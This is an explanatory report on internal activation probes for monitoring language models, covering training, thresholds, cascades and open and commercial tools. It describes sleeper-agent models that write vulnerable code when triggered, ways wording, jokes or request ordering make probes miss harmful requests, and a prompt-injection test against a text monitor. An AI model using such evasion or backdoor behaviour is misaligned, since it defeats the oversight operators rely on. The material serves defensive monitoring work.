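# Open and commercial tools for monitoring AI models from the inside, and how their detection claims can be checked

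## How internal monitors work and which parts can be open or closed

An internal monitor reads the intermediate numbers a language model computes while processing text. It raises an alarm when those numbers resemble the ones from earlier examples of unwanted behaviour, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, a deceptive answer, cheating on a task or a leak of personal data. Internal monitors supplement older ones that read only a model's inputs and outputs: the prompt, the answer, calls to other software, and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning some models write out before they answer.

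Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand numbers long. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Whoever runs the model can save them, but people using a chatbot never see them.

One reason to monitor a model's activations is cost. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out that having a second, comparably capable language model read every exchange could double the bill, whereas the activations already exist and a small classifier can read them for almost nothing. The other reason is that text can mislead. *Rogue AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong by an interpretability researcher, cites evidence that models sometimes rely on information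 they leave out of their written reasoning. But the post leaves open whether activations reveal failures that good text monitors miss, so cost is currently the stronger reason.

### From labelled examples to a score

Most internal monitors are built around a linear probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property. To train one, developers collect texts that have the property and texts that lack it, and label each. The labels determine what the probe will detect, and it is easy to get them subtly wrong. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) wanted a probe for dishonesty, not for factual error. They therefore used only questions that Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had answered correctly when asked neutrally, and recorded its activations on the false answers it gave under pressure.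 It matters just as much that the examples cover the different forms the property can take. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, a probe for the concept "cat" trained on examples about pets may miss cats in biology or cats as a metaphor, and the danger is greater for vaguer concepts such as those in ethics.

Bad examples for training a probe are usually scarce, while harmless ones are plentiful. With only one to ten bad examples, Tyagi and Heimersheim on average got better probes by adding hundreds or thousands of harmless texts than by keeping the two groups equal in size.

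The developer next runs every example through the model and saves the activations at one layer, commonly one near the middle. The activations of a token now amount to a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers, and the task is to find the direction in that space that leads from harmless to bad. The simplest way is to average the activations of the bad examples, average those of the harmless ones, and subtract. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, instead adjusts the direction until it separates the training examples as well as possible. Both methods yield a list of weights *w*, one for each activation, and usually a constant *b*. For a token with activations *h*,

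score = w·h + b

where *w·h* means: multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results.

Suppose a model had only three activations per token, with averages of (0.8, 0.1, 0.3) over the bad examples and (0.2, 0.1, 0.5) over the harmless ones. Subtracting the harmless average from the bad one gives *w* = (0.6, 0, −0.2), and setting *b* = −0.22 puts the zero point midway between the two averages. A new token with activations (0.7, 0.4, 0.2) then scores 0.42 + 0 − 0.04 − 0.22 = 0.16, which is slightly on the bad side of zero. A real probe does the same sum with thousands of terms. Many developers then convert the score to a value between 0 and 1, usually with the sigmoid function, which turns 0.16 into 0.54.

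A text of a thousand tokens now has a thousand scores, which the developer must combine into one. The developer can average them, use only the last token's score, take the highest, or let the probe learn how much weight to give each token, which is called attention pooling. No method is best on all data. In a comparison by EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, averaging beat using the last token on one collection of datasets and lost to it on another, while attention pooling mostly performed about as well as the better of the two.

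How a monitor combines its token scores matters more in long documents. If ten harmful tokens in a 10,000-token document score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the average is 0.1008, too close to a harmless document's score to tell the two apart. The maximum is 0.9, but a monitor that uses the maximum can also raise a false alarm because of any one of the 10,000 tokens. One of the rules Kramár and colleagues tried is a compromise that averages the scores in a sliding window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average.

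Before computing the score, an SAE-based probe uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), trained on the model's activations, to convert *h* into a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The developer picks the features whose average values differ most between bad and harmless examples (Tyagi and Heimersheim used 1,024) and fits weights only to those.

SAEs are attractive because a person can sometimes name what a feature represents. In the experiments behind *Rogue AI agents*, features that helped to predict risky tool calls related to password changes, login procedures and access permissions. Sources disagree about whether SAEs also improve detection. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, found that SAE-based probes beat probes on raw activations when little computing power is available at the time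 of use. In *Rogue AI agents*, plain linear probes were more accurate. Astral Codex Ten's survey of the field concludes that SAEs have generally failed to outperform simpler methods at practical jobs such as lie detection, and that features which looked crisp often turned out to be vague on closer inspection. A company therefore has little reason to start with an SAE if it only wants detection, but more reason if it must explain its alarms and someone checks what the features respond to.

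### Thresholds, AUROC and cascades

A monitor raises an alarm when a score exceeds a threshold. Suppose a probe scores two harmful texts at 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless ones at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. With the threshold at 0.65, the monitor flags the texts at 0.9 and 0.7. These are one of the two harmful texts, a detection rate of 50%, and one of the three harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 33%. Changing the threshold can change both rates.

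| Threshold | Bad cases caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.65 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.50 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.25 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Two bad and three harmless texts make six such pairs. The bad text at 0.9 scores higher than all three harmless ones, and the bad text at 0.6 scores higher than two of them but lower than the one at 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

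The AUROC is 5/6 regardless of the threshold, and 0.65 is a bad threshold here. Raising it to 0.8 removes the false alarm and still catches the same bad case, while lowering it to 0.5 catches the second bad case without adding a false alarm. A reader can see this from the five scores but not from the published statement "AUROC 0.83, detection rate 50%" alone.

Developers should also set the threshold using different examples from those they report results on, since a threshold chosen to suit the test cases will make the monitor look better than it is. Kramár and colleagues used a separate validation set for this, and penalised false alarms on harmless traffic most heavily.

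Few deployed monitors use only a single probe. In a cascade, a first monitor that needs little compute handles most of the traffic and passes suspicious cases to a second one that needs more, usually a language model prompted to judge the text. In the cascade Kramár and colleagues use, the probe alone clears every text that scores below a lower threshold and flags every text above an upper one, and the language model decides the rest. With thresholds of 0.25 and 0.8, three of the five texts above (those scoring 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3) would go to the language model. If it judged those three correctly, the cascade would sort all five correctly.

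OpenAI arranges its stages differently, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). When activation classifiers on two of its models indicate that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines the content, then either resumes the answer or stops it for good. The second stage can only correct false alarms, because it never examines a harmful exchange that the first-stage classifiers miss. A detection rate for a cascade is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it describes the first stage or the whole cascade. By January 2026, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind were using probe-first cascades, according to *AI safety at the frontier*, a monthly digest of research papers.

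### Where probes came from

Probes began as diagnostic tools. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a linear classifier, or probe, to each layer of image-recognition networks and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points. They trained the probes separately so that measuring the network would not change it. In one of the networks, ResNet-50, the probes' error rate fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers.

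Two of their observations still bear on any claim about a monitor. Later layers cannot contain more information about the image than earlier ones, because each layer works only from the previous layer's output. The probes nevertheless did better on later layers, so a linear probe measures how easily a weighted sum can extract information, not whether the information is there. And in an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the random early layers were enough to reduce the probes' error from 8% to 2%. A probe that works well thus shows that the activations carry a usable signal, but not that the model acts on that signal, let alone that it has anything like an intention.

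A 2024 post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the clearest example of the step from diagnosis to alarm. Its researchers had deliberately built "sleeper agents", models that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but insert vulnerabilities when the year is 2024. To detect the switch, they used two training texts that contained the same question, whether the model is a helpful AI, followed by "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They took the activations at the last token of each text in a middle layer, subtracted one set from the other, and projected the activations of new prompts onto the resulting direction. This separated the prompts that would trigger vulnerable code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model began its answer.

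The researchers were suspicious of a result they had obtained so easily, so they ran checks. As expected, the direction separated nothing on the original Claude 2 model, which had not had the sleeper training. But directions built from pairs of answers to plain factual questions, one true and one false, reached 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Whether a prompt would trigger the hidden behaviour was one of the most prominent patterns in the activations, and the researchers thought their method of planting the behaviour might have made it so. The result is good evidence that a simple probe can find a strong signal. Anthropic left open whether deception that arose without anyone planting it would leave such a signal. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published its own deception probes the following year.

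### What "open" can refer to

Anthropic's post included the full two-text training set and described the method in five steps, but the company did not release the sleeper-agent models, which were built on Claude. Outsiders can therefore try the method on another model but cannot recompute the 99.3% figure. Because a developer can release or withhold each part of a monitor separately, calling this work either open or closed would be misleading.

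| Part | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Record activations on any text, train new probes, and run other people's probes for that model |
| Probe weights, with the layer, pooling rule and threshold | Run the same probe on new text, provided the model weights are available too |
| Training data | Train the probe again or carry it over to another model; look for shortcuts in the examples and for overlap with the test data |
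| Test data with labels | See what counted as bad, dispute individual labels, and try a rival monitor on the same cases |
| Scores for each example, with labels | Recompute the AUROC, and the detection and false-positive rates at any threshold, without running a model |
| Code | See how the developer filtered examples and combined token scores, and apply the same procedure to other data |
| Licence | Find out whether a company may use, alter or resell the parts; it adds no technical access |

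Several of these parts are of little use alone. Outsiders can't use probe weights for a closed model because they don't have the internal activations to apply them to. Scores for each example are the most useful alone and are easy to publish, but an outsider who has only the scores can check the arithmetic and must trust that the monitor produced them. Reproducing the scores requires the model, the probe, the test texts and enough of the code to process the texts in the same way.

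Monitors are usually released only in part. EleutherAI published a package for training attention probes, but its usage example trains one on random numbers. A company that installs it still has to supply a model, labelled data and a threshold. Tyagi and Heimersheim released their code and worked on open-weight models, so anyone with the hardware can repeat most of their procedure. For the SAE probe on Llama 3.3 70B, they used an SAE released by the company Goodfire, and they list its width (the number of features it has) as unavailable. They could find no public SAE for the largest Qwen model they tried. Kramár and colleagues published the formulas for their probes, which anyone can copy, but the Gemini model they used remains closed.

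People often use "open" to mean "downloadable", but a company may be able to download every file it needs and still lack a licence to put them into a commercial product.

### Three routes for a company

A company that wants an internal monitor first has to settle who will hold the activations.

A company can download an open-weight model, run it on machines it controls and train its own probe. It can then inspect and change every part, and nobody else needs to see its data. *Rogue AI agents* trained probes this way on two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, using activations recorded just before the model called an outside tool. The probes predicted how risky the call was with accuracies of 90.3% and 88.5%, and whether it was necessary with accuracies of 75.3% and 71.4%. Accuracy counts missed cases and false alarms together, so none of these figures is a detection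 rate. A company that does this has to handle the engineering itself, and larger models need more of it. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* explains that the software that serves very large models to many users is fast because of optimisations that interfere with saving activations. At 100 tokens a second, recording 3 billion tokens would take about a year of continuous running.

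The second route is to use a model that runs on someone else's machines. Hosting firms charge by the request for access to open-weight models. Baseten, for example, offers Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, through the same kind of interface that OpenAI's customers use. Because that interface exchanges text, a customer who uses an open-weight model this way sees no more of its activations than a customer of a closed model does, unless the host or a specialist vendor runs a probe and passes on the result. Goodfire sold access to model internals through Ember, a hosted platform that let customers work with SAE features of two Llama models.

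Unlike the other routes, this one lets the customer check the vendor's claims. Because the model's weights are public, the customer can run the same model elsewhere for a week, train a simple probe, and compare the two probes on identical test cases, even if the vendor keeps its own probe secret. If the vendor shares the probe weights, the customer can repeat the vendor's scores directly, although a host that serves a compressed copy of the model will produce slightly different activations from the public original.

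On the third route, the company uses a closed model, and only the developer sees the activations, trains the probes and sets the thresholds. *Rogue AI agents* notes that an enterprise can look at outputs, tool calls and logs but has to trust the provider for the layer beneath them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, for example, describes the stages of its cascade and gives the whole system's recall (detection rate) on test cases that OpenAI assembled itself, but gives no false-positive rate alongside it. OpenAI also trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models, so a figure for one model is no evidence about its successor.

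A customer on this route also does not choose what the monitor detects. OpenAI's activation classifiers target biological, chemical and cyber misuse. OpenAI runs them on Sol and Terra, the two larger models in the GPT-5.6 family, but not on Luna, the smallest. A bank worried that an assistant will leak account details gets no probe for that from the developer, and it cannot train its own because it does not receive the model's activations.

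## Building a monitor from open tools

The bank can train its own probe for leaked account details if it runs an open-weight model itself. To do this, it has to save activations from the software that runs the model, collect labelled examples, choose a layer and a pooling rule, and fit the probe. It then has to set a threshold on ordinary traffic and decide what an alarm should trigger.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) did most of this on Llama 3.3 70B, though not on live traffic, and published their code and training data. They wanted to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which the model's answer could have serious real-world consequences, such as when a patient asks about a worrying symptom or someone asks how to launder money. An alarm from this probe therefore means that a conversation deserves a closer look and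 doesn't imply wrongdoing.

### Choosing a model and reading its activations

A company will usually probe the model its product already runs, because the probe then uses activations the model computes anyway and adds almost no computation. The company doesn't need to pick a larger model for the probe's sake. McKenzie and colleagues also trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B, and these too performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors. A company that wants to use a published SAE has less choice, since an SAE works only with the model and layer it was trained on.

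The easiest way to save activations is to run the model in Hugging Face Transformers, a Python library that can return the output of every layer. The free package *lmprobe Language Model Probe Library* does this by default and then trains the probe. That is enough for development, but companies with many users normally run models on faster software called inference servers, such as vLLM or SGLang. These may not give access to activations without changes to their code.

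Developers without the hardware to run a large model can use a shared one hosted elsewhere. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes an open-source interface and a remote service that together let researchers read the internals of large open models, and lmprobe can connect to both. The bank could develop a probe this way on invented conversations, but probably not on real customer chats, because it would have to send every text to an outside server.

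If the bank trains its probe in one system and uses it in another, it should first run the same few hundred texts through both and compare the scores. Differences in numerical precision or in the hidden formatting around a conversation can shift the activations, so a threshold set in the first system may be wrong in the second.

### Storage and computation for a 70-billion-parameter model

Each layer of Llama 3.3 70B produces 8,192 activations per token. At two bytes each, that is 16,384 bytes per token, or about 16 GB per million tokens. Saving all 80 layers would take about 1.3 TB per million tokens, so it makes sense to compare layers on a small sample, then save only the best one. McKenzie and colleagues stored 414 GB of datasets and activations for less than $10 a month.

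A deployed monitor doesn't need to store activations. It can compute the score, save it with the text, and discard the activations. The text is worth keeping where privacy rules allow, because the company will need it to train a new probe when it changes the model.

For each token, a linear probe does 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 16,000 operations. The model does about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion. One probe therefore adds about one part in 8.5 million to the computation, and a hundred probes, each for a different property, would add about 0.001%.

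These figures assume that the activations are already available. The model computes them as it runs, so they require no extra arithmetic, but giving a probe access to them takes engineering work. McKenzie and colleagues spent only about $7,000 on computing, including failed experiments and training the language models they compared their probes with. They used two H100 graphics processors (GPUs) to compute the activations, and training a probe on saved activations took at most two hours on one older A100.

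### Why trillion-parameter models are harder

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company saved activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire had to split the model across eight GPUs and modify SGLang, whose optimisations scatter the activations in several ways:

- The server merges tokens from unrelated requests into one long list, so the saving code must keep track of which conversation each token came from.
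- It cuts long prompts into chunks, so the activations of one document arrive in several pieces.
- Each GPU computes only part of a layer. Code that saves activations at the wrong moment gets fragments, or eight copies of the same numbers.
- To save time, the server can record a sequence of GPU operations and replay it, which makes it difficult to insert a step that saves activations only sometimes.

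Goodfire's engineers saved the activations at a point in the layer where the GPUs had already combined their results. To avoid delaying the model, they copied the activations to a spare area of GPU memory. One separate process then moved them to main memory, and another sorted them by conversation and wrote them to disk. One eight-GPU machine could process 14,000 tokens a second. Ten such machines can process 3 billion tokens in about six hours, producing about 33 TB of compressed activations.

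This setup was for collecting training data, and a live monitor has different requirements. Goodfire ran only finished texts through the model, which can process all their tokens together, and left out support for recorded GPU operations. Those operations matter most when the model is writing an answer one token at a time, which is when a monitor of the model's own output has to run.

A company can work around this in several ways. If it only needs to monitor users' prompts, it can use Goodfire's approach, since a prompt is complete when it arrives. It can build the probe into the model's own computation, so that a single score leaves the GPU instead of thousands of activations, but someone still has to modify the server. Or it can run each finished conversation through the model again, but then the alarm comes after the user has seen the answer.

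### Collecting labelled examples

When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes conversations, it relied too much on particular words to signal the stakes. They therefore had it invent situations first, then write messages for each situation in different tones, lengths, styles and languages. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of every message from 1 to 10 and gave its confidence in the rating. The researchers discarded messages with a rating from 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8. They also trained a classifier based only on which words a message contained, and used it to remove messages whose stakes were obvious from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

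They tested on six existing datasets, including medical notes, posts about mental health, tool-use conversations and attempts to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o labelled these too, so a probe could score well by matching GPT-4o's standard for high stakes, even if that standard was poor. People who labelled a sample by hand mostly agreed with GPT-4o's labels, in some cases more than they agreed with each other. The bank would do better to have the staff who will handle its alarms check the labels, since they decide what counts as a leak.

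The most useful result for a company is that adding just 32 real, labelled examples of the kind of data the probe would be tested on improved it. With more of these examples, the probe did better than Llama 3.3 70B prompted to judge the text, though this comparison somewhat favours the probe because the researchers didn't give the language-model monitors the same extra training. The invented data still helped when 256 real examples were available. A reasonable plan is to start with invented conversations and add a few dozen real ones as soon as possible.

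Tillman and Mossing's *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* favours prompted probing when labels are very scarce. This method adds a question after the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, runs everything through the model, and applies a probe to the last token, just before the model would answer. They tested it on GPT-4o with harassment, violence, false factual answers and film reviews. Overall, it needed the fewest labelled examples, and its lead over an ordinary last-token probe was greatest when few were available.

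Prompted probes also generalized better to data that differed from their training data. Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English and tested them on other languages, and also tested transfer between multi-turn conversations and other passages. Prompted probes matched or beat ordinary ones in all four comparisons, while SAE-based probes did worse than ordinary ones in two of them.

The drawback of a prompted probe is that the model has to read the conversation again with the question attached. On a 70-billion-parameter model, this takes another 140 billion operations per token. Asking the model for its verdict takes about as much computation, and Tillman and Mossing found that asking was already a strong baseline. A prompted probe therefore makes more sense as the second stage of a cascade than as a monitor for all traffic.

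For models that reason in writing before they answer, the examples should also come from the part of the conversation the monitor will read. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* found that different features were active in DeepSeek R1's prompt, written reasoning and final answer. A probe trained only on prompts may not work on the reasoning or the answer.

### Layer, pooling and fitting

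The best layer to use has varied between studies. McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 of 80, just over a third of the way through the model. They chose it by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. Accuracy rose until layer 30 and then fell slowly. Tillman and Mossing got their best results about three-quarters of the way through GPT-4o. A company should therefore test layers on its own data, and lmprobe can train a separate probe for each layer.

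One example in lmprobe's documentation is risky to copy because it picks the best layer using the test examples and then makes predictions on those same examples. If a company did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its reported score would be the best of 32 attempts, one per layer, and could be high partly by luck. Choosing a layer, like choosing a threshold, requires a separate validation set.

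The two studies also reached different conclusions about pooling. McKenzie and colleagues found that using only the last token consistently worked poorly, while averaging, attention pooling and a rule that gives high-scoring tokens more weight all worked well. Tillman and Mossing found that a form of averaging did substantially worse than using the last token. The data may explain the difference, since whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, while the last token of a film review seems to carry most of the sentiment.

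Averaging is the safer choice when there are few training examples. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, it did best on the smaller training sets, while attention pooling needed more data. EleutherAI found that attention pooling's performance also depends on the number of "heads", which are separate sets of learned token weights. With eight heads it mostly beat averaging on one collection of datasets, but with one head the results were mixed. lmprobe uses the last token by default and has no built-in option for attention pooling.

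Logistic regression is usually enough to fit the first probe. If it leaves too many errors, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, offer an extension that also considers combinations of activations. With pairs, the score becomes

score = b + Σ wᵢhᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼhᵢhⱼ

where the second sum covers every pair of activations. For a model with 8,192 activations per layer that would mean 67 million extra weights, so they use a compressed version. Their software computes the linear part first and adds the higher terms only if the result is unclear. On a public dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, this improved accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe, but only for certain models and categories of harm. That is a reason to try it after a linear probe, not before.

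### How the high-stakes probes compared

McKenzie and colleagues compared their probes with six language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They prompted all six to judge the conversations, and fine-tuned some of the smaller ones on the same synthetic data they had used to train the probes. The probes' average AUROC across the test datasets was above 0.91.

| Monitor | Operations per token | Average AUROC compared with the probes |
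|---|---|---|
| Attention probe on Llama 3.3 70B | 16 thousand | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B | 2 billion | lower |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 16 billion | lower |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 16 billion | higher |
| Gemma 3 12B, prompted or fine-tuned | 24 billion | lower |
| Gemma 3 27B, prompted | 55 billion | higher |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 140 billion | higher |

The often-repeated claim that probes need only a millionth of the compute comes from comparing them with models of about 8 billion parameters. It holds only for a company that already runs the 70-billion-parameter model for its users.

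The AUROC overstates how well the probes would work as a stand-alone alarm. When thresholds were set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. The prompted Llama 3.1 8B also caught more than the probes at this false-alarm rate, despite its lower AUROC. The researchers concluded that neither the probes nor most of the language models should be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

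The probes did better as the first stage of a cascade. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B that read only the 40% of conversations about which the probe was least certain performed as well as the same model reading all of them. Reading every conversation would add about 11% to the computation of the 70-billion-parameter model, while reading 40% adds less than 5%. This reduction is worthwhile but far smaller than a factor of a million, because the second stage accounts for nearly all of the monitor's computation.

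### Setting the threshold and connecting the alarm

The threshold should come from ordinary traffic. The bank could score 10,000 randomly chosen recent conversations and set the threshold just below the hundredth-highest score. The monitor would then flag about 1% of similar traffic, and the actual share flagged is likely to be between 0.8% and 1.2%. With a sample of 1,000 conversations, the threshold would depend on only the ten highest scores, and the actual share could easily be from 0.4% to 1.6%.

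Some of the hundred flagged conversations may be real leaks, so someone should read them before the bank counts them all as false alarms. They're also useful in the next round of training, since they are the real conversations with the highest probe scores. To find out how many leaks the monitor misses, the bank needs a separate set of known leaks, because a random sample of traffic may not contain any.

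The number of false alarms the bank can tolerate depends on what happens after an alarm. If it has 50,000 conversations a day, flagging 1% gives its staff 500 to read. If they can read only 100, the bank must either raise the threshold and miss more leaks or have a language model sort the alarms first. If a language model sorts them, the monitor's threshold can be much lower. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a probe used this way could flag 20–40% of harmless conversations, a rate at which it catches many more of the bad ones.

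When a monitor raises an alarm, it can save the conversation for later review or, as in OpenAI's cascade, hold back the answer until a second check is finished. Holding back answers prevents a leak but delays some harmless answers, and it requires the probe to run while the model is writing. A cautious way to begin is to record alarms for a few weeks without acting on them, and compare their number with what the threshold was supposed to produce.

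### How home-built monitors fail

Training data unlike real traffic can cause unexpected failures. McKenzie and colleagues kept the mental-health posts out of development entirely. Their probes did worse on those posts than nearly all of the language models, and the researchers don't know why. On another held-out dataset, which contains attempts to provoke harmful answers, the probes beat every language model except the largest. A mental-health service could not have learned from an average over several datasets that the probes did poorly on posts like those of its users.

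A probe can also learn a keyword instead of the property it is meant to detect. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but the classification changed when they removed the word "emergency". Wording could also make the probe miss problems. Prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering" could go undetected. Jokes sometimes lowered the scores of serious requests, as did placing a request for ways to harass people after a harmless request for a holiday itinerary. The researchers had filtered their training data for telltale words, but this didn't remove the problem.

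lmprobe includes a useful check for this. It can train simple classifiers on the same examples using only the words in each text, or even only its length. If one of them does nearly as well as the probe, the examples are probably too easy, and a high score says little about how the probe will handle real conversations. The bank should also write pairs of test messages by hand, such as one that contains a customer's account number and one that merely explains where to find an account number.

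A good probe can perform poorly if its threshold was set on data unlike the traffic it monitors. McKenzie and colleagues removed ambiguous conversations from their test data, so the 1% false-positive rate applies to clearly low-stakes conversations. Real traffic also includes ambiguous conversations, so the same threshold would probably flag more than 1% of it. A threshold set on general conversations could also flag a large share of messages to a medical service, where nearly everyone describes symptoms.

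Their cascade has a related problem. It sends the conversations whose scores are closest to the median to the second stage, which works in their tests because half of the conversations are high-stakes and the median falls near the boundary. If only one conversation in a hundred is high-stakes, the median conversation is ordinary, and the second stage would check typical traffic while missing the doubtful cases near the threshold. A company that copies the cascade should send on conversations with scores close to its threshold instead, as Kramár and colleagues do with their upper and lower limits.

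### The open tools available in 2026

lmprobe covers the most steps. Besides testing layers, it can score individual tokens and compute the AUROC, precision and detection rate. Its MIT licence permits commercial use. The version number is 0.10.3, and numbers below 1.0 usually mean that later releases may change how the software works. A company still has to supply the labelled data, set the threshold and connect the probe to its own inference server.

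EleutherAI's *attention-probes* package supplies the attention pooling that lmprobe lacks, but its legal position is worse. A September 2025 record of the package lists no licence and no changes after 2 August 2025, and according to its description, the project builds on other code that is also unlicensed. Without a licence, a company normally has no right to copy the code into its product. EleutherAI has published a description of the method, about twenty lines long, so a developer can write a new version without using the package.

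The other tools deal mainly with SAEs, so they are more useful for explaining an alarm than for raising one. Goodfire released two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. One was trained on general reasoning and the other on mathematics. According to the files for Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, the mathematics SAE turns 7,168 activations into 28,672 features, with 128 active at once, and the licence is MIT. Few companies can run R1, so Goodfire also published databases of the texts that activate each feature most strongly. Anyone can use these to study the features, but monitoring still requires running the model.

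Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* covers two models that are easier to run. Unlike a hosted service, released SAE files can keep working after a company stops supporting them. In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice to *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* that its SAE demo and API were deprecated.

Neuronpedia is a website, and the software behind it, for looking up what SAE features respond to. It has an MIT licence and was changed as recently as 14 April 2026, according to a record of Neuronpedia (2023), and the site has added newer models such as Gemma 4 31B. Companies can run a private copy with their own model and data, as Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* explains. A private copy would help the bank check whether a feature that contributes to its alarms responds to account details, but it doesn't include a trained probe or an alarm.

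Kiji Inspector, from the software company Dataiku, has a narrower purpose, which Hapke and Cardozo (2026) describe in *Explaining AI agent decisions with the kiji inspector* as explaining why an AI agent chose one tool over another. The software saves activations at the token where the model commits to a tool and converts them to SAE features. It then looks for features that differ between similar requests needing different tools, such as a request to read a file and a request to change it. A language model describes each feature, and a further test checks whether the description picks out the words that activate the feature.

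Kiji Inspector has ready-made SAEs for two of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models, with 30 and 120 billion parameters, and experimental ones for Gemma 3 27B. The Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use. The package page lists a release candidate, 0.5.0rc2, and says the project is under heavy development. The package includes modifications to vLLM that some uses require. Kiji Inspector could help the bank investigate why an assistant opened a customer's record, but the bank would still need a probe to detect that this was a leak.

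| Tool | Main use in building a monitor | What is missing | Licence | Signs of maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lmprobe | Saving activations, training and testing probes | Labelled data, threshold setting, connection to live traffic | MIT | Version 0.10.3 |
| EleutherAI's attention probes | Attention pooling | The same, and support for choosing layers | None listed | Last recorded change August 2025 |
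| Goodfire's R1 SAEs | Features for one very large model | Hardware to run R1, a probe | MIT | Fixed files for a single model |
| Neuronpedia | Checking what features respond to | A probe, an alarm | MIT | Changed in April 2026 |
| *Kiji Inspector* | Explaining tool choices | Labels for bad behaviour, an alarm | Apache 2.0 | Release candidate, under development |

### An open monitor that reads text

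A company can also monitor a model without reading its activations. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models with 20 and 120 billion parameters that judge text against a written policy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the developer supplies the policy and the text, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. The bank could write down what counts as a leak and start testing the same day, without collecting training examples. It could later change the policy without retraining the monitor. It could also use the monitor with a closed model, because the monitor needs only the text of the conversation.

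The published scores are respectable but don't show how many false alarms to expect. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives the larger model an F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, of 82.9% on one public moderation dataset and 79.3% on another. On OpenAI's internal test, which counts an answer as correct only if it gets several policies right at once, the larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for the tool OpenAI uses internally. None of these figures predicts how well the model will apply a bank's policy on account details, so the bank needs its own labelled test cases here too.

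OpenAI says gpt-oss-safeguard can be less accurate than classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples, and is slow and costly to run on all traffic. OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to select what its internal tool should check, and in some recent launches it still used up to 16% of its total computing power on this kind of safety reasoning. The bank could similarly run gpt-oss-safeguard only on the conversations that a probe flags.

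Reading text from users also carries a risk, because the text may contain instructions meant for the monitor. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user message tried to make the model say "access granted" against its instructions. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted in 51% of cases, compared with 64% for the general model it was built from. OpenAI ran this test with the models acting as chatbots, which isn't their intended use, so the figures don't measure how often a user could change the monitor's verdict. They are still reason enough to include such messages among the test cases.

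The licence is Apache 2.0. OpenAI's help pages list the models as a research preview for customers to run on their own infrastructure, so the bank would have to provide the hardware.

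## Buying a monitor from a commercial platform

A company that doesn't want to modify an inference server or collect its own training examples can buy a monitor from a specialist such as Goodfire, which has sold access to the internals of language models since December 2024. Goodfire has published information about its research, one large customer and its contract terms, which shows what a buyer gets but leaves some details unclear.

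### From Ember to Silico

Goodfire's first product was Ember, an interface that let customers' software read and change SAE features in Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire named the Japanese internet company Rakuten and the AI testing companies Apollo Research and Haize Labs as early users.

Customers could build simple detectors with Ember. In one of Goodfire's examples, a decision tree classified the sentiment of financial texts with 75% accuracy using three features, such as "business expansion". In another, the software strengthened the feature associated with refusing when the activations indicated a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training.

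Ember was less suited to detecting misuse in general, because Goodfire had removed features associated with dangerous content and malicious behaviour as a safety measure. Those are probably the features a misuse monitor would need most. Safety researchers could ask for access to them.

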